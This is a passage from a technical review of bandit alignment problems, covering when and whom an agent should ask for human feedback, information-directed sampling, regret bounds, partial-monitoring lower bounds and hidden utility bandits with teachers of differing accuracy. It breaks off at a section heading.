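A common shortcut, replacing mutual information with a variance, fails in bandit alignment problems. Russo and Van Roy propose it because mutual information can be slow to compute. The variance measures how much an action's expected reward depends on which action is best. In their ten-arm simulations, the replacement hardly changed the result, with a mean regret of 18.1. But a human query always earns −1, so its variance is zero, and an agent using the shortcut would never query the human (own derivation).

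The variance of the predicted answer works better. For a yes-or-no question, twice the variance of the predicted probability of "yes" never exceeds the mutual information. Under the flat prior, it is 0.167 nats and the mutual information is 0.193. After 26 evenly split answers, the values are 0.0172 and 0.0175 (own calculation). An agent can estimate this variance by training several networks and comparing their predictions. If three equally trusted networks put the probability of "yes" at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the answer carries 0.055 nats of information, and twice the variance is 0.053. If all three predict 0.5, the answer carries no information because the networks agree about the human, even though it is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

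The experiment by Asghari and colleagues, which chose comparisons by a similar measure of disagreement, supports this as a guide to what to ask.

Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, also use a neural reward model to choose which comparisons to collect. Their algorithm selects the prompt with the pair of possible responses that differs most from the pairs it has already compared. It then takes the response with the highest predicted reward and pairs it with a second one, chosen by an upper confidence bound or by Thompson sampling. A human says which is better, and the algorithm retrains the network on all the answers so far.

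Verma and colleagues prove an upper bound on the largest gap, over all prompts, between the best response and the learned policy's choice. The bound shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ comparisons. They report that experiments on synthetic preference data support the method, but they measure only the final policy. Every step of their algorithm is a comparison, so it chooses only what to ask, while an agent in a bandit alignment problem must also decide whether to ask.

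### Information-directed learning from human feedback

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) brings the method closer to how developers train language models. The agent works in episodes of $H$ steps, and its actions can change its state. In each episode it produces one sequence of actions with a fixed baseline policy and another with the policy it is learning. A human then says which sequence is better, and the agent never receives a numerical reward.

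The agent maximises the expected reward of a policy plus $\lambda/2$ times the information it expects to gain, instead of minimising a ratio. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight each nat of information gets relative to reward. For large environments, Qi and colleagues group nearly identical environments into cells. The agent then learns about a simplified environment that represents the cell containing the true one, rather than learning every detail. In the 16-arm problem, one could similarly round each of the 32 probabilities to one of ten equal intervals. The agent would then have at most $32\ln 10$, or about 74 nats, to learn instead of an infinite amount (own calculation).

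The paper proves that regret over $T$ episodes grows at most like $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the bound is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$. Finding the cells is slow, so the paper also proposes an approximate version that adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward at each step. This version has a regret bound of the same order, and developers could train its policy with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The main text reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much human feedback the method would save in practice.

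The proof assumes that the agent's posterior eventually concentrates on the true environment, which is a strong assumption when the reward is hidden. In a bandit alignment problem, it holds only if the agent keeps asking the human, which is the behaviour a good policy has to produce. Qi and colleagues avoid this difficulty because the human in their setting gives feedback in every episode, without penalty to the agent.

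Their information term would also need changing before an agent could use it to decide when to ask. It includes the rewards in each episode as part of the data, although the agent doesn't observe them. The approximate version leaves out the information in the human's answer. Its bonus encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar situations, but would give it no reason to ask a question.

Using a sum instead of a ratio causes another problem if $\lambda$ is fixed. In the 16-arm problem, a first question gives up 1.5 and yields at most 0.193 nats, so the agent never asks if $\lambda$ is below about 15.5. With a larger $\lambda$ it asks, but each answer about an arm makes the next one less informative. A query earns −1 and every arm earns at least zero, so the agent stops asking about an arm when the information falls below $2/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 100$, it asks at most 24 questions about each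 arm and then never asks again, so its regret is linear for the same reason as an explore-then-exploit agent's (own derivation). Qi and colleagues avoid this by making $\lambda$ grow with $\sqrt{T}$, which requires the designer to know the number of episodes in advance.

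## How low regret can go

In the 2024 simulation, the regret of information-directed sampling appeared to settle into $\sqrt{T}$ growth. The guarantee that Jeon and Van Roy prove is weaker. With $|\mathcal{A}| = 2N$ actions in total, their Theorem 9 states that

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;|\mathcal{A}|^{3/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

This is sublinear in $T$.

### Turning information into a regret bound

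The proof starts from Theorem 6, which holds for any policy:

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_t]}\cdot\sqrt{I_T}.$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is the information ratio at step $t$, and $I_T$ is the total information that the history gives about $\theta$ and $\phi$. The argument is short:

1. By the definition of the ratio, the expected loss at a step is the square root of ratio times information. A ratio of 4 and a gain of 0.01 nats mean an expected loss of 0.2.
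2. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that a sum of such square roots is at most the root of the summed ratios times the root of the summed gains.
3. The gains at the individual steps add up to $I_T$.

To use the theorem, we have to show that neither factor grows too fast. Lemma 8 bounds the information. Suppose we round each of the $|\mathcal{A}|$ unknown probabilities to a grid with spacing $\eta$. Learning each rounded value takes at most $\ln(1/\eta)$ nats. The detail lost in rounding hardly affects the observations, so it adds at most $2\eta^2\ln(1/\eta^2)$ nats per step. With $\eta = 1/(2\sqrt{T})$, the total over $T$ steps is at most $|\mathcal{A}|\ln(4T)$.

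For 32 actions and a million steps, the lemma limits the gain to 486 nats. An agent that divided its steps evenly among the actions would gain about 152 nats (own calculation), so this part of the proof is fairly tight.

### A comparison policy that sometimes asks

The ratios are harder to bound, because nobody has a simple description of what information-directed sampling does after a long history. Jeon and Van Roy instead bound the ratio of a second policy, which is easier to analyse and never has to be run. This is enough because information-directed sampling minimises the ratio at every step, so its ratio can't exceed that of any other policy with the same history.

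Their comparison policy picks an arm by Thompson sampling. It then pulls the arm with probability $1-\epsilon$ and asks about it with probability $\epsilon$. It can lose reward in two ways:

- **It may pull the wrong arm.** Thompson sampling loses much on an arm only if learning that this arm is best would greatly raise its expected reward. In that case, an outcome and an answer about the arm must together still carry a lot of information. The comparison policy obtains the answer only with probability $\epsilon$, so wrong pulls add at most $|\mathcal{A}|/\epsilon$ to the ratio at each step.
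- **It may ask.** A question loses at most 2, so asking loses at most $2\epsilon$ per step on average. Even an action that the agent has taken at almost every step still gives at least $1/(4T)$ nats. Questions therefore add at most $32\epsilon^2T$ to the ratio at each step.

If $\epsilon$ is at most 1/2, the ratios over $T$ steps sum to at most

$$\frac{|\mathcal{A}|T}{\epsilon} + 32\epsilon^2T^2.$$

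Asking questions more often makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Jeon and Van Roy choose $\epsilon = \sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|/T}$, which bounds the sum by $33\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T^3}$ (Lemma 7). Multiplying this bound by $|\mathcal{A}|\ln(4T)$ and taking the square root gives Theorem 9.

Corollary 11 contains a slip. Its lower bound on the information from an action the agent has tried $k$ times is $1/(4(k+1))$ nats. For an untried action that is 0.25, but the true value is 0.193. The corollary is derived from a correct lower bound of $1/(4(\alpha+\beta))$, where $\alpha+\beta$ is $k+2$, not $k+1$. The stated bound fails only for untried actions. The proof still holds because the question term needs only the weaker bound of $1/(4T)$, which is correct for runs of two or more steps, and the wrong-arm term uses the exact amounts of information (own derivation). The error could change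 the constants but not the order.

### What the bound is worth

With 16 arms, and so 32 actions, the bound in Theorem 9 is too loose to be useful for any realistic run. No policy can lose more than 2 per step, or $2T$ over $T$ steps, but the bound exceeds $2T$ until about 1.1 billion steps. It falls below the loss of an agent that never asks only after about 4 trillion steps (own calculation).

Much of this weakness comes from the choice of $\epsilon$. Jeon and Van Roy state the bound for every $\epsilon$ in their Theorem 20, and the best choice is of order $(|\mathcal{A}|/T)^{1/3}$. With $\epsilon = (|\mathcal{A}|/(64T))^{1/3}$, the two terms add up to $6|\mathcal{A}|^{2/3}T^{4/3}$, which gives

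$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{6\ln(4T)}\;|\mathcal{A}|^{5/6}\,T^{2/3}$$

(own derivation). The order in $T$ drops from 3/4 to 2/3 without any new idea. The bound now beats never asking after about 290 million steps. All figures below are for 32 actions (own calculation):

| Steps $T$ | Largest possible loss | Loss without questions | Theorem 9 | Same proof, better $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
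| 1 million | 2 million | 304,000 | 9.5 million | 1.7 million |
| 1 billion | 2 billion | 304 million | 2.04 billion | 207 million |
| 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 304 billion | 416 billion | 24 billion |

### The conjecture

Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the true order is $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$, the same as in the ordinary beta-Bernoulli bandit, and that a better analysis would prove it. Their evidence is the slope of about 1/2 in the simulation.

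To get such a proof from Theorem 6, one would need to show that the average information ratio stays below a constant however long the run. Regret would then be of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$ up to a logarithm (own derivation). Lemma 7 gives a far weaker bound, allowing an average ratio of about 187,000 for 32 actions and a million steps. The ratio is 0.48 at the agent's first step and about 8.5 for an agent that has pulled each arm 100 times without asking anything (own calculation). This leaves plenty of room to improve the bound, but the ratio would also have to stay low late in the run, when each observation provides very little information.

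The paper also gives no lower bound on regret for the best possible policy, leaving that to future work. So even a proof of the conjecture would not show whether some other policy does better.

### When the agent has to buy its feedback

Results on a neighbouring problem seem to contradict the conjecture. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) studies the bandit of Krueger and colleagues, in which the agent must pay a fixed cost $c$ to see its reward. The paper proves that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Krueger and colleagues had already taken the order $T^{2/3}$ from a general classification of partial monitoring games.

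In such a game, the agent knows how its loss and its feedback depend on a hidden outcome, but it sees only the feedback. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed the classification of games with finitely many actions and outcomes into four categories, according to how fast the worst-case regret of the best policy must grow. In one of their examples, a spam filter can label a message as spam or not spam, losing 1 for a mistake, or answer "don't know" for a loss of $c$. It learns whether a message was spam only when it answers "don't know". The regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, if $c$ is at most 1/2, and of order $T^{2/3}$ if $c$ is higher.

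The two-arm example from the worked instance, with $\phi$ known, is a game of the same kind. Arm 1 earns $\theta_1$ on average, arm 2 earns 0.5, and only a query gives information about $\theta_1$. Its category depends on what a query earns (own derivation):

| Reward for a query | Category | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Trivial | 0 |
| From 0.5 to just under 1 | Easy | $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms |
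| Below 0.5 | Hard | $T^{2/3}$ |
| No query available | Hopeless | $T$ |

The game is hard when asking earns a reward of −1. It would still be hard if asking used up the step but earned 0, because an agent that can hardly tell the arms apart would still lose about 0.5 by not acting.

The classification doesn't carry over directly to the full problem. When $\phi$ is unknown too, an arm's reward depends on whether two coins match, and the agent never sees both in the same step. The game would be hopeless if an adversary could correlate the coins, but in a bandit alignment problem they are independent, so the agent can learn about each one separately (own derivation).

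### A lower bound for two arms

For the two-arm example, the $T^{2/3}$ bound also follows from a direct calculation. Suppose $\theta_1$ is either $\tfrac12+\Delta$ or $\tfrac12-\Delta$, with equal probability. Only answers can distinguish the two cases (own derivation):

1. Each question loses at least 1.5. If the agent asks $m$ questions on average, it loses at least $1.5m$ on them.
2. Answers in the two cases differ so little that the agent's choice of arm is still wrong with probability at least about $\tfrac12(1-2\Delta\sqrt{m})$.
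3. Each wrong booking loses $\Delta$, so the regret is at least about $1.5m + \tfrac12\Delta T(1-2\Delta\sqrt{m})$.
4. If $\Delta$ is about $0.91/T^{1/3}$, this expression is at least $0.34\,T^{2/3}$ for every $m$.

Over a million steps, the gap is about 0.009 and the regret is at least 3,400. An agent that didn't know $\phi$ could do no better. Tucker and colleagues use the same idea with many coins, one of which has a slight bias of $(c/T)^{1/3}$. In both proofs, the gap shrinks as the run gets longer, so it is always just too small to be worth detecting.

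### Worst case and average

The conjecture concerns regret averaged over a flat prior, so this does not refute it. Under that prior, $\theta_1$ lies within 0.009 of 1/2 in only about 1.8% of problems. If each of these had a regret of 3,400, they would add about 62 to the average, compared with a $\sqrt{T}$ of 1,000 (own calculation).

A policy's worst-case regret is at least as large as its average regret under any prior. An upper bound on the worst case therefore limits the average, but a lower bound on the worst case implies little about the average under a particular prior. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) notes that researchers have used minimax theory to turn bounds on average regret into worst-case bounds. This requires a bound on average regret that holds under every prior. The two-arm calculation shows that a $\sqrt{T}$ bound can't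 hold under every prior here, because its two equally likely cases form a prior under which every policy has average regret of at least order $T^{2/3}$.

The appropriate measure of regret depends on how much the designer trusts the prior. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) is also motivated by AI alignment, but it seeks guarantees that hold for every hypothesis the agent considers and every environment consistent with that hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak doubt that an agent's hypotheses can fully describe an environment that contains other agents. Their simplest algorithm has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and a better one achieves $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. However, their agent sees each outcome and knows its value. When an agent must give up reward to learn about the reward function, no algorithm can improve the worst-case rate from $T^{2/3}$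 to $\sqrt{T}$.

The flat prior makes near-ties between arms rare. If many travellers were almost indifferent between their two best flights, the agent would waste more questions than it does on average under this prior. But the loss per trip would be small. A regret of 3,400 over a million steps is 0.0034 per step.

### Exploring for a length that suits the horizon

The same distinction affects explore-then-exploit agents whose exploration length suits a known horizon. The earlier estimate of $\sqrt{T}$ regret for them assumed that the loss per step falls like $1/\tau$ after $\tau$ exploratory steps. The following scaling argument, a heuristic and not a proof, supports that assumption and adds the number of arms (own derivation):

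1. After $\tau$ exploratory steps, spread evenly over all actions, each estimated probability is off by about $\sqrt{N/\tau}$.
2. The agent is likely to choose the wrong arm only if the best two are closer than that. Under the flat prior, the chance of such a near-tie is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{N/\tau}$.
3. A wrong choice then loses at most about $\sqrt{N/\tau}$ per step. Multiplying by its probability gives an average loss of order $N/\tau$.
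4. Balancing this against the loss from exploring, as before, gives a best $\tau$ and a total regret that are both of order $\sqrt{NT}$.

Jeon and Van Roy conjecture this same order for information-directed sampling. The argument omits constants, logarithms and the crowding of good arms when $N$ is large.

In the worst case, a near-tie is certain, so the loss per step falls only as $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. Tucker and colleagues analyse this trade-off in their Fixed-N algorithm, which makes $n$ observations and then stops observing. Its regret is at most $cn + KT/\sqrt{n}$ for some constant $K$, and this bound is smallest when $n$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. Protecting against the worst case therefore takes more exploration than keeping the average low. With a million steps and all constants equal to 1, it takes about 6,300 observations instead of 1,000 (own calculation).

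By the same rough rule, with 16 arms, 3,200 exploratory steps suit a run of about 640,000 steps, and 16,000 suit a run of 16 million (own calculation). Both exploration lengths in the 2024 experiment can be reasonable, but each suits only one horizon.

A designer who doesn't know the horizon can guess one and double it each time the run outlasts the guess. Tucker and colleagues describe a version that keeps the earlier data, and this version did not hurt performance in their test on Yahoo news recommendations. With exploration phases of order $\sqrt{T}$, repeated doubling multiplies the regret by at most a constant, since the phases grow geometrically (own derivation). The agent keeps returning to exploration, which also answers Jeon and Van Roy's objection to a single exploration phase.

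### Stopping when the answers are clear

Asking a fixed number of questions is wasteful because most problems are easy. In the two-arm example with a million steps, the best fixed plan is to ask 275 questions, which gives a regret of 898. Suppose the agent instead asks 100 questions, and asks 600 more only if the answers are close, with between 42 and 58 of them "yes". This happens about one time in six, so the agent asks about 200 questions on average, and its regret falls to about 510 (own calculation).

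Continuing this idea could also lower the order of growth. If $\theta_1$ differs from 1/2 by $\Delta$, an agent needs roughly $1/\Delta^2$ answers to tell which side it is on. Gaps below $T^{-1/3}$ aren't worth resolving. They occur with probability of order $T^{-1/3}$ and add regret of order $T^{2/3}$ when they do, so they contribute order $T^{1/3}$ on average. Averaging $1/\Delta^2$ over the larger gaps also gives order $T^{1/3}$. By this heuristic, an agent that stops asking at the right moment has an average regret of order $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithms, which is well below $\sqrt{T}$ (own derivation).

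Theory for paid observations supports the first step. *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (2012) distinguishes worst-case regret from individual regret, the expected regret on one fixed problem. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) shows that with paid observations, individual regret grows like $\ln T$, with a factor of about $1/\Delta^2$ when two arms are close. No policy that does well on every problem can achieve a lower rate, and the paper's adaptive algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors once the run is long enough.

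They also prove that, in their setting, separating exploration from exploitation need not increase regret. For any policy, there is another with no more regret on any problem that pays for observations until some stopping time, which may depend on what the agent has observed, and then repeats a single action. The construction moves all the paid steps to the front and then commits to one action, drawn at random from those the original policy would have taken on its unpaid steps.

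Their proof relies on unpaid steps giving no information. This is true in the two-arm example with $\phi$ known, but not in the full problem, where the best policy may have to go back to asking questions after further bookings. Whether that policy can also achieve regret of order $T^{1/3}$ is an open question, though near-ties between the best arms are rare under the full prior as well.

Tucker and colleagues propose a practical stopping rule that requests another observation only if it would lower an upper bound on future regret by more than $c$. In simulations with two arms, this rule did better than Krueger and colleagues' mind-changing cost heuristic when the gap was large or the run long. The heuristic stopped earlier but committed to the worse arm more often. Schur and colleagues compared their own adaptive algorithms with Fixed-N on problems with 50 related arms, averaging over 30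 runs. Fixed-N had clearly higher regret, which they attribute to its fixed exploration length.

There may therefore be stronger alternatives to information-directed sampling than the two fixed schedules in the 2024 paper, even when the horizon is unknown. If the heuristics are right, a schedule that doubles its horizon would match the rate conjectured for information-directed sampling, and an agent with a good stopping rule could beat it. Jeon and Van Roy did not test either of these alternatives.

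## Modelling people who make mistakes and differ in price

So far the agent has had one human to ask, and every question has cost the same. In practice, developers collect feedback from many people, who often disagree. Freedman and colleagues cite three influential projects that treated all their feedback as coming from a single person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If two equally accurate people made mistakes independently, those rates would mean each picks the better option only 76% to 87% of the time (own calculation).

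In the hidden utility bandit, which Freedman and colleagues revised in 2026, the agent decides whom to ask as well as when.

### Items, arms and teachers

A hidden utility bandit has three main parts:

- **Items.** Each item $i$ has a utility $u_i$ that the agent never sees. The agent knows only the lowest and highest values a utility can take.
- **Arms.** Pulling an arm produces one item at random, with probabilities that the agent doesn't know. The agent sees the item and earns its utility.
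- **Teachers.** All teachers know the utilities and agree on them. Each has an accuracy $b$ (Freedman and colleagues write $\beta$) and a price, and the agent knows both.

At each step the agent either pulls an arm or asks a teacher which of two items is better. A random rule picks the two items, so the agent chooses the teacher but not the question. The agent tries to maximise its expected sum of rewards, discounted by a fixed factor $\gamma$ per step.

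Teachers make mistakes according to the Boltzmann formula, which comes from statistical physics:

$$P(\text{teacher picks } i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{b u_i}}{e^{b u_i}+e^{b u_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

Suppose the items are worth 8 and 5 and the teacher's accuracy is 1. The gap is 3, so the teacher picks the better item with probability $1/(1 + e^{-3})$, or about 0.953. If the gap were 1, the probability would drop to 0.731 (own calculation). A teacher with an accuracy of 0 picks at random, and one with a very high accuracy almost always picks the better item.

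### How it differs from the beta-Bernoulli problem

The beta-Bernoulli problem of Jeon and Van Roy differs from this model in several ways:

| | Hidden utility bandit | Beta-Bernoulli bandit alignment problem |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Discounted sum of rewards | Long-run average reward |
| Question | Which of two items is better? | Yes or no, about one arm |
| Who picks the question | A random rule | The agent |
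| Who answers | Several teachers with different accuracies and prices | One human, always at a price of 1 |
| Preferences | One utility per item, shared by all arms | One separate preference per arm |

These are mostly differences between two instances. Apart from the discounting, a hidden utility bandit fits the general definition of a bandit alignment problem, with the utilities as $\theta$, the arms' item probabilities as $\phi$, and asking each teacher as a separate human query (own derivation).

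Sharing preferences across arms greatly reduces the number of questions a system must ask. A system that recommends a thousand conferences with three kinds of paper has only three utilities to learn. However, someone must divide the world into items beforehand, and two papers of the same kind then have the same value.

Comparisons reveal only differences between utilities, so they can't show how much a pull is worth. Because the agent gives up a pull to ask a question, it needs the known limits on utility to decide whether asking is worthwhile (own derivation).

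### Why a less accurate teacher can be more informative

The conference recommender shows why the size of a difference matters. If application papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, the conference ICLR is worth 6.6 and ICML 5.6. If application papers are worth only 6, ICLR is worth 5.0 and ICML 5.2. (A third conference, AAAI, has mostly theory papers and is worth less than either.) ICLR is the better choice only when an application paper is worth more than about 6.33, which is 1.33 more than a benchmark paper (own calculation). The recommender therefore has to find out how much better application papers are, and it can't learn this from a professor who compares them with benchmark papers and never makes a mistake.

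Take four professors, and suppose first that an application paper is worth either 8 or 6, with equal probability. The last column covers a different uncertainty, in which the two kinds of paper differ by 3 but the recommender doesn't know which is better (own calculation):

| Accuracy $b$ | Picks "application" if it is worth 8 | Picks "application" if it is worth 6 | Nats per answer about the size of the gap | Nats per answer about which is better |
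|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.7% | 50.2% | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 99.3% | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| 50 | almost 100% | almost 100% | practically 0 | 0.69 |

The most accurate professor settles the order with one answer, and further answers add no information. The professor with an accuracy of 1 makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap.

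*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simulated restaurant recommender. The recommender had to learn how much users care about cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness by questioning any of 21 teachers with accuracies from 0 to 4. Before each of 100 questions, the algorithm chose the teacher whose answer should leave it with the smallest expected error. Over 100 repetitions, this gave better estimates than always asking the most accurate teacher, always asking one with an accuracy of 1, or choosing a teacher at random. The algorithm started with accurate teachers to learn which options were better, then moved to less accurate ones to learn how much better they were.

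The effect depends on why people make mistakes. If a professor misreads one question in ten however far apart the papers are, the error rate stays at 10% and can't be used to estimate the gap (own derivation). Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann formula leaves out systematic biases, and that a person may be more accurate on some subjects than on others.

Freedman and colleagues use the conference example to argue that asking a professor with an accuracy of 0.01 can be more informative than asking one with an accuracy of 50. The gap between the answer probabilities is larger for the less accurate professor, but only just. The recommender would need about 40,000 of that professor's answers to tell 50.7% from 50.2% reliably, whereas about 11 answers from a professor with an accuracy of 1 would be enough to distinguish the same two cases (own calculation, with a standard error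 of half the difference).

### Whether the information pays

Even 11 questions can be too many. Suppose the value of an application paper, either 8 or 6, is the recommender's only uncertainty, and each day counts for 99% of the day before, so the weights again add up to 100 (own calculation):

- If it never asks, it recommends ICLR every day, for an average of 5.8 and a total of 580.
- If one day of asking settled the matter, it would average 5.9 from the next day on, for a total of 584.
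- If it took two days, the total would be 578, which is less than for never asking.

The whole loss comes from days without a recommendation. If all days counted equally, the benefit of asking 11 questions could make up for that loss after about 650 days. The discount factor can therefore determine whether the less accurate teacher is useful to the agent at all.

### Estimating a teacher's accuracy

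All this assumes that the agent knows how accurate each teacher is. To estimate accuracy from answers, one can turn the Boltzmann formula around. If a teacher picks the better of two items with probability $p$, then

$$b\,(u_i - u_j) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Because the left side is a product, different combinations of accuracy and gap can produce the same preference rate. A professor who prefers application papers to benchmarks 95.3% of the time could have an accuracy of 1 and see a gap of 3, or have an accuracy of 3 and see a gap of 1. ICLR is the better conference in the first case, and ICML is better in the second (own calculation).

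Freedman and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking every teacher about the same pair. The unknown gap in utility then scales every teacher's accuracy rating by the same factor, so the agent learns how accurate the teachers are relative to one another. To get absolute ratings, it has to know the gap for at least one pair. The agent could also learn the accuracies along with the utilities, but that makes the problem larger and harder to solve.

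They tested the method on two simulated teachers with accuracies of 0.01 and 1, using 1,000 random steps and rescaling the estimates so that the higher one was 1. Over 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, which they consider accurate. The square root of that error is about 0.25, which is 25 times the lower teacher's true accuracy (own calculation). The method can tell a good teacher from one who is almost guessing at random, but this test gives little reason to trust finer distinctions.

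The paper also derives upper and lower bounds on the number of questions needed to learn the utilities. Both formulas give a smaller number when the required confidence is higher, which can't be right (own derivation), so they don't help estimate how much feedback to collect.

### Active teacher selection

To decide when and whom to ask, Freedman and colleagues rewrite the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a general model of decisions in which the agent can't see the full state of the world and must infer it from observations. Here the hidden state consists of the utilities and the arms' item probabilities, which stay fixed while the agent's belief about them changes.

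An exact solution is out of reach even for small cases. With three conferences and three professors, a single step can turn out in 27 ways: three kinds of paper from each conference, and six combinations of question and answer from each professor. Five steps can turn out in about 14 million ways (own calculation). Active teacher selection therefore uses tree search, which examines only a sample of possible futures:

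1. The agent draws a possible set of utilities and item probabilities from its current belief.
2. It simulates a sequence of pulls and questions in that imagined world, and records each one as a branch of a tree.
3. At the end of a branch, it estimates the value of all later steps with a simple rule: keep pulling the arm that looks best.
4. It repeats this many times, takes the first action with the highest average result, updates its belief with what it observes, and starts again.

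For step 3, pulling the arm that looks best worked better than random pulls or random actions, because it is closest to what the agent will actually do.

By looking several steps ahead, the agent can account for the value of a second answer that is useful only together with a third. The knowledge-gradient policy misses this value, and so does the method of Barnett and colleagues, which considers one question at a time. But the rule in step 3 never selects a question, so the agent can still undervalue the first answer if changing its choice would take more answers than fit in its tree (own derivation).

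Jeon and Van Roy object to this approach. They point out that even an ordinary bandit can be written as a partially observable decision process, but practitioners rarely solve it that way because the solvers don't scale. They think the framing distracts from simpler methods such as information-directed sampling, which doesn't plan ahead. Neither paper reports an experiment comparing the two methods on the same problem, so for now the choice between them rests on scalability.

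### The conference experiment

Freedman and colleagues tested active teacher selection on 20 conference-recommendation tasks, each with its own utilities and mix of papers, and ran every method 25 times on each task for 1,000 steps. The three professors had accuracies of 0, 0.01 and 50, and none charged anything. The comparison methods included three explore-then-exploit agents, which pulled arms and asked questions at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, then always recommended the conference that looked best. Two other agents acted at random throughout, and one of these never asked questions.

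Active teacher selection earned the highest discounted reward and had the most accurate utility estimates after 1,000 steps. It asked fewer questions at the start than the explore-then-exploit agents, but kept asking occasionally to the end. The agents that explored for 100 and 200 steps found the best conference about as often, but earned less because they spent longer exploring.

This is weaker evidence for choosing when to ask than it looks, because the comparison isn't fair. The explore-then-exploit agents could ask only the middle professor, whose accuracy was 0.01. When that professor compares an application paper worth 8 with a theory paper worth 1, the answer is right 51.7% of the time (own calculation). Active teacher selection could ask the professor who is practically never wrong. Some of its advantage must come from having a better teacher, and a fixed schedule with that teacher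 might have done nearly as well.

In a second comparison, Freedman and colleagues isolated the effect of choosing the teacher by running active teacher selection again with a randomly chosen professor answering each question. This version earned less reward, pulled all three arms about equally often and usually failed to identify the best one. The result supports their claim that the choice of teacher matters, at least when two of the three professors are close to useless. The difference would presumably be smaller with more evenly matched teachers.

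They also varied the prices of asking the three professors, which were 1, 2 and 3 multiplied by a common factor. As the factor rose, the agent asked less, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less total reward.

### The vaccine study

The second experiment applies the model to a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The arms are Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine. The items are symptoms, with a utility of 8 for none, 3 for a cough and 0.5 for a fever. Instead of teachers, the agent chooses among diagnostic tests, which are a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test. With the symptom rates in the study, Vaccine A has an expected utility of 7.5, Vaccine B 5.75 and no vaccine 5.0.

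Freedman and colleagues report that active teacher selection earned a high reward and identified Vaccine A as the best. The explore-then-exploit agents also identified it but spent too much on tests. An agent that picked an arm at random for every patient and never tested earned slightly more than active teacher selection, but didn't identify the best vaccine.

They attribute this to the cost of testing, but the fees are small, and the agent loses more by earning no utility on the steps it spends testing. Random choice earns an average of 6.08 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that began with PCR tests and then always gave Vaccine A would earn less than random choice if it tested for more than about 20 steps (own calculation).

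The random agent therefore did well on the stated objective but served the purpose of a trial badly. Freedman and colleagues say a trial should both find the best vaccine and limit infections while it runs, but the discounted sum rewards finding the best vaccine only through its effect on roughly the next hundred patients. Using the long-run average reward would reverse the ranking, since always giving Vaccine A earns 7.5 per step. A designer who wants a short trial to identify the best vaccine could instead add a reward for a correct recommendation at the end.

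The choice of zero point also affects how attractive testing looks. In this model a step spent on testing is worth 0, which is less than the utility of a patient with a fever. If the designer subtracted 5 from every utility, so that leaving a patient unvaccinated also counted as 0, the vaccines would be just as good as before, but the agent could test for about 70 steps before falling behind (own calculation).

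Freedman and colleagues price the tests at \$1.20, \$42 and \$62 and say they multiplied these prices by 0.05, which would give 0.06, 2.1 and 3.1. But their table lists 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31, which corresponds to a factor of 0.005 (own calculation).

The accuracies are also puzzling. The listed values of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54 match tests that are right 59%, 79% and 93% of the time if the utilities of a healthy and an infected patient differ by 1, but the listed utilities of "no symptoms" and "fever" differ by 7.5. With that gap, the Boltzmann formula makes the survey right 94% of the time and the antigen test wrong about once in 20,000 comparisons (own calculation). If the simulation used the printed values, its tests were much cheaper than the text states and much more reliable than real ones. The study is best treated as a proof of concept, which is how Freedman and colleagues present it.

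### Limits of the model

Active teacher selection works with small problems in which the utilities and item probabilities take a limited number of values. The vaccine study used a finer grid than the conference tasks, which made its state space five times as large and the problem harder to solve. For a reward model with millions of parameters, approximations would have to replace the exact updates, such as a set of networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. Freedman and colleagues call this a significant engineering challenge. They also chose tasks in which learning the utilities is harder than acting on them, whereas both are hard when training a language model.

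The model assumes that all teachers want the same thing, so it treats every disagreement as a mistake. Suppose most professors prefer application papers, but one prefers theory and says so nine times out of ten. The formula for estimating accuracy would give this professor a negative rating, but the model's minimum is 0, so the agent would treat the answers as random and stop asking this professor (own derivation). Freedman and colleagues leave how to combine different values to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

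They also warn that accuracy ratings may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. If the ratings are biased, the agent will ask some groups less often and may miss what those groups know. Prices can have a similar effect if experts are expensive because they belong to a privileged group. As remedies, they suggest requiring a fair distribution of questions among groups and auditing the ratings for bias.

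## Checking that the model fits the task

Every regret bound so far assumes that the modeller has described the environment and the human correctly. Because the agent never sees its reward, it can be wrong for many steps without any sign of the error. The modeller therefore has to check these assumptions, in some cases before the agent takes its first action.

### The human only answers questions

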